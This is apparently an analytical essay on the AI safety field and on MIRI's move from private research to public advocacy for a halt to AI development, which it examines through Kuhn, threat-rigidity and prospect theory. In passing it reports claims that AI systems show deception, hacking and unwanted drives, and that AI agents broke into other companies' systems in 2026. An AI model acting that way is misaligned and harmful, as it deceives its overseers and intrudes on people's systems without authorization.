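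### Young sciences and knowledge that is hard to write down

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described how sciences begin. A mature science has a paradigm, an achievement that researchers accept as a model for further work. The paradigm gives them problems worth solving and a standard for recognizing a solution. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers belong to rival schools that disagree about methods as well as answers, and each writer feels obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

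Kuhn's example was electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was the basic phenomenon and repulsion a side effect. Others treated the two as equally basic, and a third group treated electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Most of them eventually accepted a common theory that grew out of Benjamin Franklin's work, partly because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

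AI safety resembles this early stage. Its researchers disagree about whether powerful AI will work like present systems, and therefore about whether experiments on present systems are useful. They have no equivalent of the Leyden jar, a puzzle that everyone agrees a good theory must explain. MIRI's wish to rebuild AI from new foundations would look stubborn in a mature science, but by Kuhn's account it is normal in a young one.

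Small groups in any science also depend on what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded by using written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. If alignment research depends on similar knowledge, researchers have a good reason to hire people they have worked with, and newcomers will find the published work confusing even if nobody is hiding anything.

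MIRI made this argument about itself in 2018. It compared its research to Faraday's notebooks and noted that Archimedes could solve some calculus problems nearly two thousand years before calculus became something a student could learn. It recalled that conversations about AI risk in 1998 tended to go in circles, whereas by 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid the same confusions by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It concluded that such clarity usually begins in a small community and spreads quickly once the ideas are coherent. It also complained that no AI journal or conference would accept a paper whose main result was that its authors were slightly less confused.

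The argument is plausible but hard to test. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. The reviewers were unimpressed, but since MIRI expected this in either case, their reaction doesn't show whether it had made such progress. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which is slight evidence in its favour. He may have understood the work better, but people who find such questions promising may also spend longer on them, and he had collaborated with MIRI.

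The examples of Faraday and the laser builders suggest that a young field should tolerate long, untidy publications and arrange for people to visit one another. MIRI's ideas were hard to convey because the field was young, but that doesn't explain why MIRI decided to share fewer of them.

Kuhn's account also doesn't explain why an agenda would narrow. He expected a young science to contain many schools, and agreement to come only after one of them achieved something impressive. The 70 or so research agendas in the 2025 review fit this well, but hundreds of people rushed into mechanistic interpretability before it had explained much that its rivals couldn't.

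Funding could explain the difference. An eighteenth-century experimenter could do a lot with a glass tube and silk thread, and didn't need his rivals' approval. AI safety researchers need salaries and often a great deal of computing power. Campos and Schiff note that early donors had to choose whom to fund without established signs of credibility, because the field had no specialized university programmes and few proven successes. Donors in that position rely on recommendations from people they trust, who tend to recommend work like their own. A young field with a few large donors can therefore converge before it has the evidence that Kuhn thought would produce agreement.

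### Whether the field opens as it grows

If youth is the main cause of insularity, the field should become more open as it grows. Its staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 by McAleese's estimate, and Coefficient Giving's annual commitments are on course to rise sixfold in two years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the MATS training programme takes around 100 people a year, that it admits 4–7% of applicants, and that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Those admission figures imply roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants a year.

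With so many applicants, a programme can recruit well beyond a circle of friends. But turning away at least 93% of them gives its selectors a lot of power, and if they prefer people who think as they do, more applications will only let them be choosier. The high share of alumni who stay in the field could mean that the training is good or that the programme picks people who were already committed.

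Established researchers from other disciplines are a better test, because they arrive with their own reputations and habits. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers, and Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. The founders also want to involve mathematicians, economists and lawyers.

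RESI's aims are close to MIRI's old ones. Its founders think that testing and patching AI systems can't show that serious problems are absent, and they want precise definitions of safety and designs that provably meet them. They believe they have limited time to do this. Yet they promise to collaborate openly and share ideas early, and they cite urgency as one reason, because they want others to use their results quickly. MIRI cited haste as a reason to share less. So organizations with similar research and a similar sense of urgency can adopt opposite publication policies.

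RESI has not yet shown that it will keep this promise, and its founders may worry less than MIRI does about helping capabilities research. They also come from cryptography, where researchers usually publish a method so that others can try to break it. The comparison suggests that newcomers can bring in the norms of an older science, which would make a young field more open before it develops norms of its own.

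Another newcomer, the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after first speaking to him. A grantmaker can trust a Fields Medal as a sign of ability without relying on personal connections, but a talented unknown has no such advantage, and the same large funder still decides whom to fund. When Coefficient Giving looks for people to found new organizations, it also gives special attention to staff at the leading AI companies, many of whom already belong to the field's social circle.

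Entering the field has probably become easier, at least for people who are distinguished or well trained. There is much less evidence that outsiders have gained influence over which research gets funded.

### How these causes interact with threat

A shortage of money is the kind of threat that organizational researchers usually study, and MIRI faced one in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a sixth of a larger grant it had considered, and warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. If financial threat caused MIRI's secrecy, the secrecy should have eased after the larger grant of 2017, but it increased. Funding and threat-rigidity are competing explanations here, because the money that let MIRI afford secrecy also removed its most obvious threat.

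Funding and threat could combine if the donor is frightened. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking now expects powerful AI sooner than before, and one of the funder's teams plans specifically for its arrival within the next few years. Grantees might then choose quick, conventional projects because the funder pays for those, even if they aren't frightened themselves. An outsider would see many organizations narrow their research and could easily mistake this for many separate reactions to threat.

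So far, Coefficient Giving has mostly not behaved as threat-rigidity theory predicts. Under the theory, an alarmed organization should move decisions upward, save money and stay with familiar partners. Coefficient Giving has instead moved more decisions to the grantmakers who know each case best, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It is also spending far more and looking for new founders. The main exception is its growing reliance on very large grants, though even there it is backing a new organization.

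A field's youth could also prolong the mistakes a frightened group makes. In a mature science, such a group still has to satisfy reviewers who don't share its fear, but in a young field it can reasonably reply that no qualified reviewers exist, as MIRI nearly could in 2016. Recent years offer a way to separate the two explanations, because the field has grown while many of its members have come to expect powerful AI sooner. Recruitment and outside review should have widened if youth was the cause, and contracted if threat-rigidity was. The arrival of mathematicians and cryptographers supports the youth explanation for recruitment. To test outside review, one could compare 2016 and 2026 by the share of large grants that experts from outside the field assessed before the funder decided.

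## MIRI's turn to public communication as a test of the theory

Between 2021 and 2026, MIRI's leaders grew more alarmed and MIRI became a much more public organization. A simple version of threat-rigidity predicts instead that more alarm should have made MIRI more closed and more attached to its existing work.

### From private research to a public campaign

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new plan after its engineering-heavy research programme failed. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI wrote that it had continued some older research on a smaller scale and talked at length with other people working on AI risk. It had also helped set up a shared office for other safety organizations, including Redwood Research, and it often directed researchers to Redwood if they didn't fit MIRI's unusual niches.

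From November 2021 MIRI published many of these conversations, which were long written debates between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, such as Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. In one exchange, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability, a reader who had thought both men equally likely to be right about the pace of AI should now favour him by about two to one. This is modest evidence from a single question, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

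On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that people should help it die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because each doubles the odds. The date left readers unsure how seriously to take the post, but his despair was real. He had written a few months earlier that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

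MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, and Yudkowsky then began to address a general audience. He gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and in March he published an article in TIME that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. In December, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on AI risk, which the majority leader opened by asking them how likely a doomsday scenario was.

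MIRI gave two main reasons for prioritizing this kind of work. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also had more hope of public action, because ordinary people and policymakers had reacted better than it expected. Even so, it wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, though every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

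MIRI's main objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Harlan Stewart, who revived the newsletter in 2024, announced a technical governance team to study how such rules could work. The team started with two people and aimed to have five to eight by the end of the year.

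In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI wrote that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and to "shatter" the range of acceptable political opinion rather than shift it. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI's governance team wrote a draft treaty to go with it.

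The campaign grew in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published in June, introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would listen to its views on extinction. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign with an agency called Don't Panic, with ads planned for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York.

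### More alarm, less secrecy

MIRI had come to expect human-level AI sooner than it did in 2017, when its staff thought such AI might well not arrive by 2035. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll on when it would arrive, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

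MIRI published this poll in a footnote to its strategy update, including answers that differed from the majority view. The mean was 14.6 years, much higher than the median, because one researcher expected to wait 52 years. If ten people answered (MIRI didn't give the number), the other nine would have averaged 10.4. An organization enforcing a common view could easily have omitted the outlier, or reported only that most of its researchers expected human-level AI within ten years.

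MIRI printed a staff member's dissent from the whole strategy in another footnote of the document announcing it, which few charities do. The dissenter agreed that MIRI could help with communication and policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater advantage in the longer term and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments. They expected little from regulation in the next one to three years, and thought MIRI could do more by giving technical arguments to government advisers and AI companies than philosophical ones to the public.

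The dissent may have had some effect. The governance team's first tasks included studying safety standards and the weaknesses of companies' own safety policies, which is close to part of what the dissenter proposed. But MIRI may have planned that team anyway, and the dissenter lost on the larger question. MIRI promised in the update to expand the research team and continue alignment research, but by the end of 2025 it said it was doing a small amount of in-house alignment research.

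All this counts against the simple prediction, but it is closer to Staw and colleagues' expectation that a group which thinks it will lose becomes more quarrelsome and less tightly run. MIRI expected to lose, published a dissent and replaced its chief executive. The details fit less well. Soares moved from chief executive to president and stayed one of MIRI's main spokesmen, Bourgon was already chief operating officer, and the dissent was polite. There is no sign in these documents that anyone had challenged the leaders' authority. If both tighter and looser control count as confirmation, MIRI's record is a weak test of the theory, so it is fairer to judge the theory by its better-known prediction of closure.

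MIRI's new openness is also weak evidence about why it had been secretive. Neither an argument that AI will kill everyone nor a draft treaty helps anyone build AI, so an organization that withheld research only because it was dangerous would publish both while keeping its old technical results private. Much of MIRI's 2017–2020 research does appear to remain private. This is consistent with the dangerous-information explanation, but it doesn't show that the withheld results were dangerous.

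In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, gave a different reason for MIRI's remaining reticence. He wrote that MIRI published no complete list of its outputs and spending because it wanted to stay flexible, not because it feared speeding up AI. He added that readers overestimated how much MIRI withheld out of that fear.

### The case that MIRI stayed rigid

MIRI had made a habit of outreach during its community-building years, from 2006 to 2012, so returning to persuasive writing when its research failed could be a well-learned response. The argument is strongest for Yudkowsky, who began the new campaign by doing what he had practised most. It is weaker for the organization, because MIRI's earlier outreach mainly addressed technically minded people who might do research, whereas it now writes for elected politicians and their staff, gives evidence to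 parliamentary committees and drafts treaty clauses. MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that it was relatively new to communications and policy and was probably making mistakes.

MIRI also had trouble moving away from its familiar spokesmen. In 2024 its communications team said that it did not want to invest in Yudkowsky's fame, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck, and that it hoped to find another public face. Its largest project in 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, followed by many interviews with them. That looks like a retreat to a known strength, although publishers and interviewers want well-known people, and neither man could easily have transferred his reputation to a new spokesman.

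A second argument is that MIRI has again committed all its work to one aim. Apart from running costs, it budgeted $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance, for 2026. Both programmes assume that governments can be persuaded to halt AI development. If that is wrong, both will fail, even with good treaty research and a bestselling book. The concentration index is therefore close to 1 when measured by aim, although by activity it is 0.51, almost the same as for the even split of 2016.

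MIRI's governance team did compare this aim with alternatives. It analysed four possible ways for the world to respond to advanced AI and concluded that all except a halt carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The team published the analysis in late 2025, about two years after MIRI had adopted the halt as its objective, so it may have served mainly to justify an existing decision. Even so, a single aim is normal for an advocacy group, such as one that campaigns against landmines.

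The most serious argument is that MIRI became open about its conclusions without becoming more open to correction. Threat-rigidity concerns how an organization takes in information, so the number of articles and interviews is almost irrelevant to the theory.

MIRI's documents support both readings. The communications strategy says that discussions with very technical audiences are important for "putting ourselves on trial", because only such people can hold MIRI to a high standard. But it also says that MIRI wanted its first communications staff to write well, argue validly and share its perspective. MIRI hoped to relax this last requirement once the team was larger, and had found it easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach good writing to someone who already agreed. A campaign needs employees who believe its message, but such people are less likely to notice when the message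 is wrong.

MIRI also rejected advice about its tone. Several people told Gretta Duleba, who ran its communications, that it should be more diplomatic and save its credibility for when it mattered. She replied in the strategy that other organizations already did this, that audiences were tired of manipulation, and that only the full message could justify the drastic laws MIRI wanted. Her reply shows that MIRI had heard the advice and had reasons for refusing it. She also acknowledged that MIRI might lose invitations as a result.

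Outside review has probably improved for MIRI's governance team, which had six papers accepted for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Workshop review is usually lighter than main-conference review, and reviewers for a workshop on technical AI governance probably already took the subject seriously. But MIRI did not choose these reviewers, and its private research was rarely reviewed by people it had not chosen.

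### Objections to the new strategy

One reader of MIRI's communications strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. The reader thought it premature to shut down a field because of informal arguments and analogies, and mainly complained that MIRI rarely predicted anything that would happen before the disaster, so nobody could check its theory in time.

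Others answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. A further reply was that anyone with a forecast for 2100 also has one for 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where it will appear beforehand. That seems right, since a theory should predict some of what happens along the way, even if it can't predict all of it.

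Sabien gave MIRI's side of this argument, while stressing that it was only an employee's opinion. People can confidently predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will win a game even though they can't foresee the moves. But they trust Stockfish to win because it has won a huge number of games, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Sabien also said that AI systems now show the deception, hacking and unwanted drives that MIRI had warned about for years. These successful predictions support the claim that advanced AI will be hard to control much more than the claim that it will kill everyone. Another commenter made this distinction and accused Sabien of defending the milder claim when MIRI's book made the stronger one. Sabien said that the two were consistent and endorsed both.

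In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent. Her most relevant charge is that they don't update their views. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined AI that programmers would write by hand, and for years he was sceptical of neural networks, a scepticism he has since admitted was a mistake. The book is about neural networks but reaches the same conclusions as before. Collier argued that the shift to neural networks could have made MIRI less worried, since present systems absorb some human values by learning from human writing.

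Sabien replied that the type of AI was never central to the argument. Yudkowsky had thought alignment would be hard even if developers understood every part of the machine, and they understand neural networks much less well, so the shift to neural networks made the problem worse. This reply is coherent and explains how someone could reasonably keep the same conclusion. But if a complete change of technology could only have strengthened the conclusion, it is fair to ask what evidence would have weakened it. Sabien also said that the book's online supplement dealt at length with the argument about human writing, and accused Collier of getting basic facts about the book wrong.

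MIRI's stubbornness about alignment is weak evidence of threat-rigidity, because MIRI already held its view before 2017. Rising alarm could at most have made that view harder to give up.

In the same discussion, one of MIRI's critics claimed that its staff typically responded to disagreement with rage. The critic later looked up some of the old exchanges, found that they had misremembered important details, and told readers to treat those recollections as unreliable. Sabien's replies were long and mostly patient, though sometimes irritated. One employee's behavior on a forum isn't enough to establish how MIRI treats criticism internally, but it doesn't suggest that MIRI has stopped reading its critics.

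Other objections concern the consequences of the book's plan, in which nuclear powers would threaten to strike any country that broke the ban. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* argued that this could itself start a nuclear war, and doubted that the great powers would trust one another to keep their promises. MIRI's memo on Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance, updated in October 2026, partly answers these objections. It suggests that China might join an agreement, but says little about what would happen if a nuclear-armed country refused.

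Some readers thought MIRI had made a bad trade, because it would have little political influence but might discourage people from doing technical research. The prediction about political influence looks too pessimistic. MIRI says members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in a congressional chamber in January 2026. It is hard to check whether MIRI discouraged technical research, but any discouragement did not stop the field's technical staff from growing between 2022 and 2025.

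The advertising campaign has had a mixed reception even among sympathetic readers. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the video never defined superintelligence or explained why it would lead to extinction, so the emotional scenes only persuaded viewers that extinction would be bad. Another reader thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI could kill everyone.

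### Would prospect theory explain it better?

Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when they face a loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed it in 1979, asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. If a loss of *x* dollars feels as bad as *x*^0.88, a certain loss of $50 scores 31.3, while a 50% chance of losing $100 scores 0.5 × 57.5, or 28.8. The gamble feels less bad even though both options lose $50 on average. George and colleagues add that the prospect of a loss makes managers search harder and consider options that are less familiar or less socially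 accepted. One of their examples is a university that adopted new budgeting practices when it was about to lose funding.

If survival and extinction are the only outcomes that matter, prospect theory makes no special prediction about MIRI's choice, even though MIRI expected the greatest possible loss and took up a bold plan that it thought would probably fail. Suppose that continuing with research gives humanity a 5% chance of survival and a public campaign gives it 8%. A cautious person and a gambler will both choose the campaign if they want humanity to survive. MIRI made this kind of argument when it said that every other plan looked even worse, and the argument requires no taste for risk.

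Attitudes to risk matter for things MIRI could lose along the way, such as its reputation and access to officials. MIRI risked these by choosing blunt language. The risk of war is a larger example, if The Spectator is right. Yudkowsky warned in "Death with Dignity" against clinging to clever schemes that work only under convenient assumptions, and MIRI repeated the warning in 2024. People desperate to avoid a loss are usually drawn to such schemes, so MIRI knew of the danger, at least in principle.

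The table applies George and colleagues' scheme, which separates resources from control, to MIRI.

| What managers see | Response the scheme predicts | Nearest case at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of resources | Unconventional and risky | None just before the change |
| Gain of resources | Conventional and cautious | The large gifts of 2021 |
| Loss of control | Conventional and cautious | Despair about alignment research, 2020–2022 |
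| Gain of control | Unconventional and risky | A receptive public in 2023 |

Prospect theory covers the first two rows, and it implies that MIRI's finances should have made it cautious. The despair in the third row should have had the same effect. Only the opportunity in the last row would predict a bold departure, and the evidence for that prediction is weak in general, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not find the expected effects of opportunities. George and colleagues note that when losses and uncertainty are extreme, the predictions of prospect theory come to resemble those of threat-rigidity. Extinction is about as extreme a case as there is, so even prospect theory might have predicted that MIRI would become rigid.

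### Failure, then an opening

The simplest account is that MIRI's research failed, it spent two years without a good replacement, and then an opportunity appeared. The order of events fits. Yudkowsky's interview and article in early 2023 were trials that took little effort, and their reception surprised MIRI. It announced a new strategy and hired people to carry it out only after that.

MIRI's turn to public communication seems to have required both the failure of its research and an opportunity to reach the public. In 2018, when MIRI was hopeful about its research, it saw less need for outreach. In 2021, after the research had failed, it saw little prospect of persuading governments and kept looking for technical ideas. Other organizations also appealed to the public after ChatGPT had made people curious about AI. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause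 in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety followed in May with a one-sentence statement on extinction that many leading scientists and company heads signed. Neither group had a failed private research programme to abandon, which suggests that the opportunity mattered at least as much as the failure.

MIRI kept expanding as the opportunity grew. Its communications team had about seven people at the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. *MIRI Newsletter 125*, an outside summary of MIRI's March 2026 newsletter, reports growth from five to thirteen, though it gets the chief executive's name wrong. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. MIRI responded with an article, "Meeting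 the moment", and two months later with the advertising campaign.

Ordinary learning explains why MIRI changed its activity better than it explains what MIRI chose to keep. MIRI concluded that nobody would solve alignment in time, but its own failure was weaker evidence for this than it may have seemed to people inside the organization. MIRI had tried one unusual approach with a small staff. Its failure would be strong evidence about everyone else's chances only if the problem itself was too difficult, and Soares wasn't sure that it was. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about other approaches mostly because of their older view of the problem.

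MIRI may not be able to learn from the campaign in the same way. Soares could judge the research programme by whether it was producing the understanding he wanted, and MIRI dropped it within four years. A campaign for a treaty may show no result until governments sign one. In late 2025 MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, and wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. Sabien was already calling the book a "slam dunk", in reply to a reader who had asked how MIRI could tell. Much of the attention in 2026 came from a resignation at Anthropic and from AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, neither of which MIRI caused, so even a dramatic change in public opinion would be a poor measure of its work.
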